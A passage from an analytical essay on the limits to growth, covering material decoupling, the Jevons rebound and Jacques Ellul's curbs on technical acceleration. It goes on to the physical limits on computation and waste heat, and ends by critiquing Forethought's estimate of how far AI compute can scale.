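Worldwide, the decoupling is relative, meaning that resource use is still growing, but more slowly than output. The International Energy Agency reported that energy demand grew by 2.2% in 2024, while the world economy grew by 3.2%. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 106 billion in 2024, an average increase of 2.3% a year. World output grew roughly fivefold, so a dollar of output needed about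 30% less material in 2024 than in 1970.

Some rich countries have reduced their total energy use while their economies grew. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, though its economy had grown by more than half. Such figures can understate the resources a country relies on if it imports goods it used to make. *The Material Footprint of Nations* (Wiedmann et al., 2015) corrected for this by counting the raw materials behind everything a country consumed, wherever they were mined. It found that a country's footprint tended to rise by 6% when its economy grew by 10%. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that material use and carbon dioxide emissions often grew more slowly than the economy but rarely fell while it grew.

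This record gives little support to the view that growth will stop requiring more material. But tonnage is a crude measure of scarcity, because about half of it is sand, gravel and other building minerals, and a tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of copper. Total tonnage could fall while a shortage of one metal held back an industry, or double without any metal becoming scarce.

### When efficiency increases consumption

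Jevons supported his paradox with the example of Scottish ironmakers. They cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, but total coal consumption then rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because cheaper iron attracted many more buyers. Economists use the term "rebound" for the part of an expected saving that disappears. In the Jevons paradox, the rebound is larger than the whole saving.

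The size of the rebound depends on how strongly people respond to a lower cost. Suppose that energy is the only cost of a service such as heating, and that demand for the service rises by η% when its cost falls by 1%. If e is efficiency, energy use is proportional to e^(η−1). These are the results of doubling efficiency:

| Response of demand (η) | Energy use afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|
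| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 141% |

Measured rebounds for household energy in rich countries are mostly small. A 2009 review by Steve Sorrell and colleagues of the evidence on heating, cooling and driving concluded that the direct rebound was probably below 30%. People who buy a more efficient car drive somewhat more, but their time for driving is limited. Effects across the whole economy are larger, because people spend the money they save on other things that use energy, and cheaper energy services help industries grow. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of these wider effects and concluded that the effects might cancel more than half of the expected savings. The estimates vary a lot, partly because no one can observe the same economy without the efficiency gain.

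Over long periods, people can use vastly more of a service as it gets cheaper. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that by 2000 artificial light in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and that each person used 6,500 times as much. Incomes had also risen fifteenfold, so the lower cost doesn't explain all of the increase. But the rebound is probably much larger for a new service with many undiscovered uses than for one that people already have enough of. Computing seems closer to the first kind, like lighting in 1800, than to the second, like driving today.

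The Jevons paradox implies that better technology can exhaust a stock of fuel sooner, but it is a much smaller threat to technological progress. If the supply of electricity is fixed, higher demand raises its price but cannot increase the amount people use, so a machine that does twice as much with each kilowatt-hour still doubles the work that the supply can support.

### The limit that substitution leaves

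Economists are right that a finite stock of a resource does not have to stop growth by itself. People can replace oil with uranium or sunlight and copper with aluminium, and they can learn to use less of a material that has no good replacement. Anyone who argues that growth will stop because resources run out has to show that substitution is difficult and that invention is too slow.

Energy is different because people can replace one source with another but cannot do physical work without any energy. An ordinary computing operation that erases information needs at least a certain amount of energy. If the power supply is P and each operation needs at least E, a computer can perform no more than P/E of these operations per second. Better ideas can reduce the number of operations a task needs, raise P or bring real machines closer to E, but they cannot make a fixed power supply support an unlimited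 number of these operations per second.

Stiglitz allowed for this sort of limit. In Smith's volume, he listed a maximum possible efficiency among the conditions for a serious resource problem, and added that the problem was immediate only if people were already close to that maximum. If machines used 1,000 times the minimum energy, their efficiency could improve at a continuous rate of 3% a year for about 230 years before reaching the maximum, or at 30% a year for about 23 years.

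## What limits to technique did Jacques Ellul describe?

The economists' answer to scarcity depends on a steady supply of inventions. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and historian of institutions, expected inventions to arrive faster than people could put them to use, and thought this would eventually slow progress. His argument would apply even if the Earth had unlimited coal, copper and oil.

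Ellul's subject was technique, or efficient methods of every kind, including tractors, assembly lines, filing systems and advertising campaigns. The English translation of his 1977 book calls technique "technology".

### Why technique keeps growing

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, Ellul used the word "self-augmentation" for the way technique grows without anyone deciding that it should. Almost everyone in a modern society tries to improve the methods of their own job, as when factory workers put ideas in a suggestion box or teachers adjust their lessons, but nobody plans the combined result. People in different countries also have similar tools and problems, so they make the same discoveries at about the same time. By 1939, he wrote, atomic research was almost equally advanced in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France.

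Each improvement can also create a problem that requires another improvement. When households installed disposal units in their kitchen sinks, the waste polluted the rivers. Bacteria could break it down, but they needed a lot of oxygen, so people then had to find a way to add it to the rivers.

Ellul proposed two laws of technical progress. Within a given civilisation, it is irreversible, and it tends to be geometric rather than arithmetic. Techniques disappear only when a whole society collapses. A single technique can meet a barrier, as aircraft did at the speed of sound, but he saw no barrier for all techniques together. He compared their progress to counting, because one can always add 1.

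Ellul's comparison to counting supports less than he wanted, because someone who keeps adding 1 never reaches a last number but never speeds up either. His geometric law is also weaker than it sounds, because a geometric progression is ordinary exponential growth. He called this acceleration because each year adds more than the year before, but the growth rate never rises.

### How many combinations are there?

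Ellul (1977) explained the geometric law in "The Problem of Acceleration", a chapter of *The Technological System*. Most new techniques combine old ones, so the more techniques people have, the more ways there are to combine them. The parts of the radio, the television and the car were all on the market before anyone put them together. Research on very low temperatures led to superconducting magnets, which engineers then built into many other devices.

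He illustrated this by saying that four factors give 24 combinations and five give 120. These are the numbers of ways to order four or five things (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). If order doesn't matter, four factors make only 11 combinations of two or more.

| Techniques | Pairs | Combinations of two or more | Orders of the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 3,628,800 |
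| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Order can matter, for instance when the techniques are steps in a chemical process. By any of these counts, the possibilities soon outnumber the techniques. Only the third column grows roughly geometrically, doubling with each added technique. Pairs grow more slowly and orderings much faster. All of these counts show growth per added technique, not growth per year.

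Ellul adds, almost in passing, a point that is important for growth over time, which is that every successful combination becomes an ingredient for further ones. Suppose people start with four techniques, and in each round every untried pair yields one new technique. The total grows faster than exponentially, from 4 to 10, 49, 1,180 and then 695,614. In practice, though, somebody has to try each pair, and most pairs are useless. If a laboratory can test 100 pairs a year, it will find at most 100 new techniques a year, however many pairs remain untried.

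Weitzman's (1998) well-known economic model of this bottleneck, in *Recombinant Growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the better plant varieties that breeders get by crossing existing ones. The model has the same feedback as Ellul's argument, but it places the ultimate limit in "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Charles Jones later built on this by treating ideas as recipes whose productivity depends partly on luck. The number of possible recipes is practically infinite, and people's capacity to process them is again the constraint.

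So the supply of combinations rules out one reason for progress to stop, but does not determine how fast it goes. Ellul similarly called endless acceleration a "potentiality" that would become real only if technique developed in a vacuum. But his bottleneck comes later than Weitzman's. Weitzman was concerned with turning an idea into something usable, and Ellul mostly with what happens when a society tries to use it. Hiring more researchers would relieve Weitzman's bottleneck but could make Ellul's worse.

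### Why Ellul counted use instead of invention

Ellul judged technical progress by diffusion, the spread of a technique into general use, so an invention that never left the laboratory did not count. Much of his argument depends on this choice, because laws, budgets and habits affect an invention's use far more than they affect its discovery.

The same choice makes acceleration very hard to measure. Comparing two decades would require knowing when each invention had spread widely enough to count, and how important it was. Ellul thought a precise study was impossible, and he questioned other people's evidence even when it supported his own law. The French journalist François de Closets had listed the time from basic research to finished product as 40 years for the electric motor, 35 for radio, 16 for X-rays, 5 for radar and 3 for the transistor. Ellul replied that a few chosen examples do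 not make a trend, and that the count could begin with the scientific discovery or the first components, and end with a prototype or mass sales. As counterevidence, he cited a 1965 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that the delay between discovery and application had hardly changed since 1900.

His own figures for computers have a similar weakness, because they show an enormous jump in speed but not a rising rate of progress. Adding two ten-digit numbers took four thousandths of a second in 1951 and one five-millionth of a second in 1960, a 20,000-fold speedup. But he puts the 1955 time at a few tenths of a millionth of a second, so nearly all of the gain came in the first four years. His figure for 1964, several hundred billionths of a second, is no shorter than the one for 1960.

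### Curbs from outside

People who apply a technique have to fit it into an existing society. Ellul thought that legal, social and political institutions could adapt, but not several times within a few decades. For example, engineers knew how to extract minerals from the ocean floor, but nobody had settled who owned them. If the strongest countries took them, the result would resemble sixteenth-century colonisation. If all nations received equal shares, nine-tenths of the minerals would stay on the ocean floor, because only two or three powers could mine them.

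**Training** also takes time. A student might spend three years learning to use one type of computer and then find that employers had moved on to another. According to Ellul, data processing needed 50,000 more programmers and 25,000 more analysts in 1970, and fewer than half of them had been trained. Programming had risen from 10% of the cost of a computer system in 1950 to 50% in 1960, 70% in 1970 and about 80% in 1973. He concluded that beyond a certain stage "man is the decisive curb on development".

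Programming acts as a curb because cheaper machines save less as programming's share of the cost grows. When programming is 10% of the total, halving the price of the machines makes the whole system 45% cheaper. When programming is 80%, it makes the system only 10% cheaper. This is a case of low elasticity of substitution, with programmers as the scarce input. But programming's share would also rise if machines became very cheap while programmers cost the same as before, so the rising share doesn't by itself show that computing was slowing down.

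Ellul also considered **public refusal**. Since about 1970 the French press had been full of strikes against efficiency, scientists who doubted the value of their work, and fears about pollution. Young people might refuse to become the 220,000 computer specialists France was said to need. Ellul thought anxiety might prove the most effective curb of all, but he found most of this protest emotional and expected much of it to pass. An example in his notes suggests how easily it can. In 1976 Swedish voters brought to power Thorbjörn Fälldin, who had promised that the country would have no nuclear plants by 1985. In office he faced the loss of 10,000 industry jobs and the prospect of asking Swedes to use much less energy. His government put off opening a finished plant until the following spring and appointed commissions to study the rest.

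His case that **the state** limits technique is less convincing. Ellul argued that technique needs large governments to coordinate it, but that their planning and bureaucracy then get in its way. For example, France and the United States had been quarrelling since 1965 over satellite links between aircraft and control centres, although the engineering was easy. But he admitted that he could list a hundred cases of research that governments had made possible. He did not compare the two effects, so it is unclear which is larger.

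**Rising costs** could slow progress even if everyone wanted it. In the past, new techniques had produced a surplus that paid for the next ones. Ellul suspected that this surplus was no longer enough, because each advance required a larger investment than the last, though he called this "merely a tendency". The budget of the American space agency NASA fell from $5.25 billion in 1965 to $3.3 billion in 1971, and its workforce from more than 400,000 people to 140,000. He took this as a sign that even the United States could not pay for every field at once, though he also thought space research had entered a routine phase. He warned against exaggerating the economic limit, since by his account a $130 billion war had not shaken the American economy. The full price of the car would also include side costs from accidents, disability pensions, road works, noise and dirty air.

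De Closets pointed out that there can never be more researchers than people, or a science budget larger than the whole economy. Steady growth would reach these limits quickly. In 1954, Ellul claimed that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every ten years for a century and a half, which would be a roughly 33,000-fold increase. If one person in a thousand did research and the population stayed the same, ten more doublings would make everyone a researcher within a century.

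**Congestion** affects information as much as traffic. The organisers of a 1964 congress on atomic research collected everything published on the subject since 1950, and Ellul repeats an estimate that one scientist would need twenty years to read those fourteen years of research. In that time other scientists, even if they worked no faster, would publish enough for almost twenty-nine more years of reading. In practice specialists share the reading, but then somebody has to connect what they have learned. **Complexity** creates this extra work, because a larger system needs more people to coordinate it, and eventually people to coordinate the coordinators. Computers could help, but in the 1970s they were expensive, specialised and soon out of date.

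Past investment is a further obstacle. By 1970, Ellul wrote, industry had invested so much in electronics, and trained so many people in it, that no one could consider replacing it with fluidic devices, which perform logical operations with flows of liquid or gas instead of electric currents, however good the alternative was. He thought a socialist economy would have the same difficulty. Existing techniques could keep improving, but switching from one whole set of techniques to another would become harder and harder.

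Ellul took an objection to all of these curbs from the Italian engineer Roberto Vacca, whose analysis he respected. Vacca argued that noise, crowding, expense and anxiety would not restrain growth, because people prefer technology to almost anything else and will tolerate these problems to have it. Growth would continue until the large systems broke down, and both technology and population would then fall enormously. Such problems slow technique only if people are unwilling or unable to bear them. The shortage of trained people therefore seems a stronger argument than public anxiety, because a company that cannot find programmers has to wait even if its managers want more computers.

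### How technique gets in its own way

Rapid progress can also interfere with itself. Ellul's main example was medicine, where he said the most advanced methods lost their value every three or four years. Before thousands of patients can benefit from a new method, hospitals need expensive equipment and specially trained staff, which take a long time to provide. By the time they are ready, the method is largely obsolete. Hospitals cannot simply start again, because each treatment depends on dozens of other techniques that people have adapted to it.

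This argument needs more than a long delay. If hospitals always adopt a treatment ten years after its invention, ordinary medicine improves just as fast as research did ten years earlier. Suppose the best available methods improve at a rate g, and the delay before general use lengthens by d years every year. The methods in general use then improve at the rate

g(1 − d).

If the delay is constant, d is zero and practice improves as fast as research. If the delay grows by six months every year, practice improves half as fast.

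Ellul also observed a widening gap between what technique makes possible and what people actually do with it. The gap can widen without any slowdown. If the best methods become twice as good every five years and people always adopt them ten years late, practice stays at a quarter of the best level while the absolute gap doubles every five years. A slowdown would require delays that keep growing, or users who stop adopting new methods. Ellul reported a belief that complex technologies were taking longer to develop, but his best evidence, the RAND report, suggests that the delay had stayed about the same for decades.

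Research can also become repetitive. A young field produces many inventions and competing designs. Eventually one design wins, and researchers then spend more of their time on small improvements or on making a product look different from its competitors. Ellul asked whether this slows technique as a whole or whether new fields take over from the old ones. He did not answer, although his writing on self-augmentation suggests that new fields take over.

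The broadest internal limit Ellul described is that different techniques have to fit together. When progress is moderate, a field that falls behind can catch up or people can find a way around it, but when progress is very fast, slow fields hold up the others. Ellul drew here on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who argued that the parts of a machine gradually become so specialised that they interfere with one another, until an engineer reorganises the whole and gives the parts new functions. Ellul thought the entire technical system might have reached such a point of saturation, and cited Vacca's claim that large systems were becoming unable to function.

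However, Simondon's idea can support the opposite conclusion, because he thought this kind of interference leads to the next advance. Ellul accepted this for machines, but he said nobody knew whether anyone could reorganise a system as large as modern technique. An engineer can redesign a machine, but no one is in charge of all techniques at once.

### What Ellul thought about scarce resources

Ellul expected disorder, rather than a shortage of materials, to slow the whole technical system. His chapter on acceleration opens with *The Limits to Growth* and its concerns about limited farmland and dwindling reserves, but he used the book to ask how growth might end. He considered three possibilities and accepted none of them: a deliberate halt, as Meadows and colleagues proposed, collapse, as Vacca expected, or a gradual loss of speed. He thought malfunctions would pile up and cause disorder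 because the system lacked feedback, by which he meant a means of correcting errors at their source. The summary *Ellul and Technique* adds that such feedback may now be developing. If it does, people could repair many malfunctions before they accumulate, and this part of his argument would be much weaker.

Ellul often treats scarcity as a reason for faster technical progress. He wrote in 1954 that technique was using up wood, coal, oil and even water, and that only a growing number of inventions could make up for the loss. Two decades later he gave the examples of solar and geothermal energy, which hardly anyone had been interested in until oil became a problem. This explains why people look for substitutes but gives no reason to expect that they will find them in time.

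Ellul dismissed claims that technical progress was nearly over. Victor Hugo had said this of the railways. In 1945 an economist, Wolf, declared that past progress left only a small margin for future progress, shortly before some of the fastest technical change in history. In 1970 an expert thought computers could hardly get better, but by 1972 IBM had introduced virtual memory. The American writer Lewis Mumford had argued more carefully that the physical world limits what machines can do. Ellul agreed, but replied that "we are very far from knowing the limits of the physical world". He noted that the speed of light limits how fast a computer can work, but that engineers could still improve its storage or have it begin one calculation before finishing another.

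Ellul had already granted in 1954 that machines could not multiply without end. He wrote that another century of progress would be enough for his purposes, so the existence of a limit alone did not undermine his argument.

He did find a place for the finite world, in a distinction he took from the social critic Ivan Illich:

- **Thresholds** are conditions of survival. The amount of drinking water is a threshold for population, and the finite universe is one for technique. People who cross a threshold suffer the consequences, whether or not they knew where it was.
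- **Limits**, in Illich's sense, are boundaries that people set for themselves when they could go further. A town that bans cars from its centre has set a limit, even if it has enough fuel and space for them.

A limit, unlike a threshold that scientists can calculate, requires a decision about how to live. Ellul thought that only such decisions could bring technique under control, and that they would make people freer. Zero growth was not enough, because a society might stop growing only to survive and have no better idea of what it wanted. He also thought voluntary limits were unlikely, because people in a technical society assume that they must do whatever they can do.

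### What Ellul predicted

At the end of the chapter Ellul makes several claims about the future:

1. Acceleration cannot go on indefinitely, and curbs will become more frequent.
2. One can expect "a perceptible slowdown in the entire system during the next thirty years".
3. Nobody can foresee exactly when a slowdown will come, or in which fields.
4. The slowdown will probably affect only the application of physics and chemistry. Techniques of organisation, psychology, conservation and repair will grow, and acceleration may simply continue there.

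The first and third claims are compatible, as with any S-curve in its early years. The second is harder to defend because it specifies a period. A few paragraphs later, Ellul calls it "absolutely gratuitous" to extend present trends beyond a dozen years. His forecast relies on the curbs he has described, not on a trend, but he doesn't estimate how strong they are, and nothing in the chapter supports the specific figure of thirty years. The forecast appears to be a judgment he shared with others, including a former NASA official named Sheldon, who expected a "recess" while people repaired the damage existing technologies had done.

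The conflict between the second and fourth claims is more serious. A slowdown cannot affect the entire system while acceleration continues in another part of it. Using different measures could reconcile the two claims. Machines and materials might improve more slowly while the total amount of technical activity, including management and pollution control, kept growing as fast as before. But then almost any outcome would fit the forecast, because factories that stopped improving would confirm the slowdown and more sophisticated advertising would confirm the shift. Testing the forecast or applying it to AI requires choosing a measure first, and Ellul believed that no precise one existed.

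Ellul's most useful idea still holds despite this problem. Most of the curbs he described limit how fast people can learn new techniques, reorganise around them, pay for them and connect them. These curbs might mean that a society needs ten years to absorb an invention, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), Ellul repeated that techniques advance geometrically and withdrew part of the forecast in his 1977 book. He admitted he had been wrong to assume that a field would settle down once its products were good enough, and that the computers of the time were already fast enough. Scientists then found they needed machines a thousand times more powerful for their calculations. He saw the same pattern in nuclear technology, lasers, space travel and genetic engineering.

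The correction damages his claim that successful fields become repetitive, because people with a better tool often find new work for it. It does not affect what he wrote about training and institutions. By then he had some experience of that difficulty himself. In 1978 Ellul had started a book about the effects of computers on society, but the field changed so quickly that he was always two years behind, and he gave up after two hundred pages.

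## How far away are the limits set by physics?

When Ellul wrote in 1977 that people were very far from knowing the limits of the physical world, physicists had already worked out one that applies to computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, would pay for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

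### Can a computer avoid erasing information?

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws that govern particles never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit must move elsewhere. If it moves into the random motion of molecules, entropy rises by at least k ln 2.

The bound applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

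In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps. It can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backward to return its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. The computer recovers the energy it uses in each step. Engineers have built reversible circuits that lose considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But real machines make errors, and erasing a wrong bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Reversible computing could therefore avoid most of the heat, but not all.

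### The fastest possible computer

A reversible computer would still have a maximum speed. In quantum mechanics, the time a system needs to change into a clearly different state depends on its energy. From this Lloyd derives the largest number of operations per second for a computer with energy E:

2E / (πħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If a one-kilogram laptop could use all the energy in its mass for computation, it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors would not change the total. Lloyd also finds that one kilogram in a volume of one litre could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because that much energy in that space can take only a limited number of different states.

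Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made one error in ten billion operations, correcting those errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored a bit. Such a computer would also have to be almost perfectly reversible. If it erased one bit in every million operations at room temperature, it would give off about 29 trillion watts of heat, more than all the power people use today. Designers would have to solve the problem of removing heat long before a computer reached Lloyd's maximum speed.

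### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Current chips are also very far from Landauer's bound. The H100, an Nvidia processor for AI data centres, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 250 million times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of this gap engineers could close with the usual kind of chip. CMOS is the technology behind almost all current processors. In their model, an operation uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

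energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

They estimated a range for each quantity in the most efficient CMOS chip that anyone could build:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance of a centimetre of wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
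| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Even the lowest switching energy is about ten times Landauer's bound, because a transistor has to hold its state reliably. The lowest transistor count comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using about 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch during an operation. Switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage helps a great deal, but below about 0.1 volts a practical chip would have trouble distinguishing 0 from 1.

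Ho and colleagues then drew many random combinations from these ranges. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation costs 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. On that basis the best possible chip would be about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is large, because one standard deviation covers a range from roughly 40 to 1,000 times. (The paper gives Landauer's bound as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but this hardly matters because the switching range comes from other studies.)

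The limit on chips' energy efficiency is the nearest of the limits in this section. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023. The limit also restricts how cheap computing can become. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, the same $33,000 would buy only about 11 times as much computing, unless chips became more efficient or electricity got cheaper.

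But the estimate applies only to CMOS. Ho and colleagues left out reversible circuits, signals carried by light, and designs that combine memory with processing. Any of these might replace CMOS, just as other fuels replaced coal, although none is certain to work on a large scale.

### Why using energy warms the Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air, and a lamp's light warms the walls. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Fusion power would not change this, although it emits no carbon dioxide.

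Waste heat is a tiny problem today. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts, which is 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The extra greenhouse gases in the atmosphere add 2.7 watts per square metre. But energy use has typically grown by 2% to 3% a year. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), chose 2.3% because it gives a factor of ten per century, and calculated the temperature after t years:

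T = [(F(1 − α) + p₀e^(rt)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

In this formula, F is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the fraction of that sunlight the Earth reflects (29%), and σ is the constant that relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. The term p₀ is people's energy use in 2000, about 0.1 watts per square metre of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, and r is the growth rate of that use. The final 33 degrees are greenhouse warming, which Murphy holds constant. The surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, when people would be releasing about twice as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

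Murphy presents this as an illustration of how absurd it is to extrapolate growth, not as a forecast. Life would be in trouble much sooner, so Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, considered two lower thresholds. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 °C, the Earth could begin to lose its water to space. Balbi and Lingam concluded that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Starting from today's energy use, their equations give these times:

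| Growth in energy use | Years until 6 °C of warming | Years until 42 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 630 | 840 |
| 2.3% a year | 270 | 370 |
| 15% a year | 45 | 60 |

The model treats the planet as a single surface that always reflects 30% of sunlight, and it leaves out any effect of warming on clouds or the atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming. When they tested it on the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while a full climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Such errors barely change the dates, because growth is exponential. Even a tenfold cut in waste heat would delay them by only 230 years at 1% growth and 16 years at 15%.

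Only the last row of the table seems relevant to AI. Nachtrieb and Smith calculated that the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years if the world's total energy use grew by 15% a year. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) treats this as the result of demand from data centres, but Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share at 1.5% of electricity in 2024, and therefore at less than 1.5% of all energy. Starting from that share adds at least 28 years. The calculation also assumes that AI's energy use keeps growing at the same rate for about a century, from a small fraction of the world's energy use to thousands of times today's total.

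In Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, an economist suggests beaming waste heat into space. The physicist replies that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, while waste heat is spread out in the random motion of molecules. Heat pumps could concentrate it in very hot radiators, which lose heat faster, but the pumps would need energy too.

Solar power is a partial exception, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. In the ideal case, they cause about 30% as much warming as the same amount of energy from fusion or fossil fuels. But the supply is limited to the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 173,000 terawatts, or roughly 8,500 times as much power as people use now.

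### What expansion into space would add

People could escape the limit on waste heat by moving power stations and computers off the Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. At Murphy's rate of growth, people would need all of it in 1,300 years. After another 1,100 years, they would need the output of every star in the Milky Way, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

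Exponential growth fails in space because nobody can travel faster than light. After t years, people who set out in every direction could have reached at most a sphere with volume

(4/3)π(ct)³,

where c is the speed of light. If resources are spread evenly, the supply within reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time. Its growth rate is 3/t, which means 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. Growth at any fixed percentage must eventually overtake it.

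In principle, energy use could keep growing tenfold per century for another 600 to 700 years after people had used all the Sun's power. This estimate uses the density of stars near the Sun, about four per thousand cubic light-years, and assumes that every star is as bright as the Sun and that people spread out at the speed of light. In practice, growth would slow much sooner. Balbi and Lingam estimate that chemical rockets would take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars. For forecasts about this century or the next few, the Sun is effectively the last new source of energy.

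### Forethought's estimate of the room left for AI

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses limits like these to estimate how far AI can progress. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the paper a "rough research note". The paper measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. For example, if a new training method halves the operations needed for the same result, effective compute doubles.

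| Source of progress | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹² times (range 10⁹ to 10¹⁵) |
| Chip technology | about 10² times with current technology, or 10⁶ near Landauer's bound |
| Chip production | about 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth, and another 10⁹ with all the Sun's power |

**Software.** Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Before OpenAI had released a model called GPT-6, Forethought projected that training it would take 10²⁹ operations. If an operation is equally useful in both, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought allows for another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain's efficiency, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, often learn from poor material, and have brains that evolution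 had to build from living cells.

**Chip technology.** The lower figure is the roughly 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. The higher figure comes from Forethought, which assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. Landauer's bound would then allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Reversible computing might allow even more.

**Chip production.** Forethought estimates that data centres use 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that AI accounts for 10% to 20% of that. AI therefore uses 0.1% to 0.3% of all electricity, and this share could rise 100-fold to between 10% and 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or roughly five orders of magnitude more.

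Forethought calculates a total of 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 if chip technology also improves, and 23 if chip production also expands on Earth. With all the Sun's power, the total is 32.

### Which assumptions are weakest?

The 3,000-fold increase in energy looks too high for a planet that people want to keep living on. It would require capturing about 60,000 terawatts, over a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Panels that turned 20% of sunlight into electricity could not supply that much even if they covered the whole planet. Even perfect panels would warm the surface by about 10 °C according to Balbi and Lingam's equations, well above their first threshold, unless people reflected other sunlight back into space.

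*Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on Murphy's blog Do the Math, gives a more practical figure. It assumes that panels with 20% efficiency cover all land, which is 28% of the Earth's surface, and it counts only the 70% of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That leaves about 7,000 terawatts, or roughly 340 times today's energy use. This is still a generous ceiling, because covering all land with panels is hardly realistic.

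The 100-fold rise in AI's share of electricity depends on a very small starting share. Nachtrieb and Smith put the share for AI alone at 1.5%, as high as Forethought's figure for all data centres. If they are right, a rise to between 10% and 30% would be only a 7- to 20-fold increase. Together with the lower figure for solar power, this reduces the room for chip production to grow on Earth from 300,000-fold to about 2,000- to 7,000-fold.

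Forethought's higher figure for chips is also doubtful. It assumes ten erasures per operation, which is close to the number of bits lost in the final answer, so nearly all the intermediate steps would have to be reversible. Even the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues used has 16 AND gates and 12 adders. The figure also leaves out the energy needed to charge wires and keep transistors reliable. The six orders of magnitude therefore apply to a new kind of computer rather than an improved version of the present one.

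The software estimate adds the most room for improvement and has the least basis in physics. No known law sets a minimum number of operations that a system needs to learn something. A newborn's brain also starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, so a lifetime of learning is only part of the work. The usual reply is that researchers need to find a good structure only once and can then copy it into every system. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how hard that structure is to find. The comparison with the brain rests on an existing example, but the extra four to ten orders of magnitude are a judgment about how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

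Forethought also assumes that the gains multiply, so software written for today's chips would be just as efficient on very different ones. Effective compute is not the same as capability. If each tenfold increase in effective compute improved AI systems by the same small step, a trillion-fold increase would amount to only twelve such steps.

### How much room is left?

Suppose software never improves again, chips reach only the CMOS limit, and chip production grows by the lowest of the figures above. The remaining room is then

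200 × 2,000 = 400,000 times

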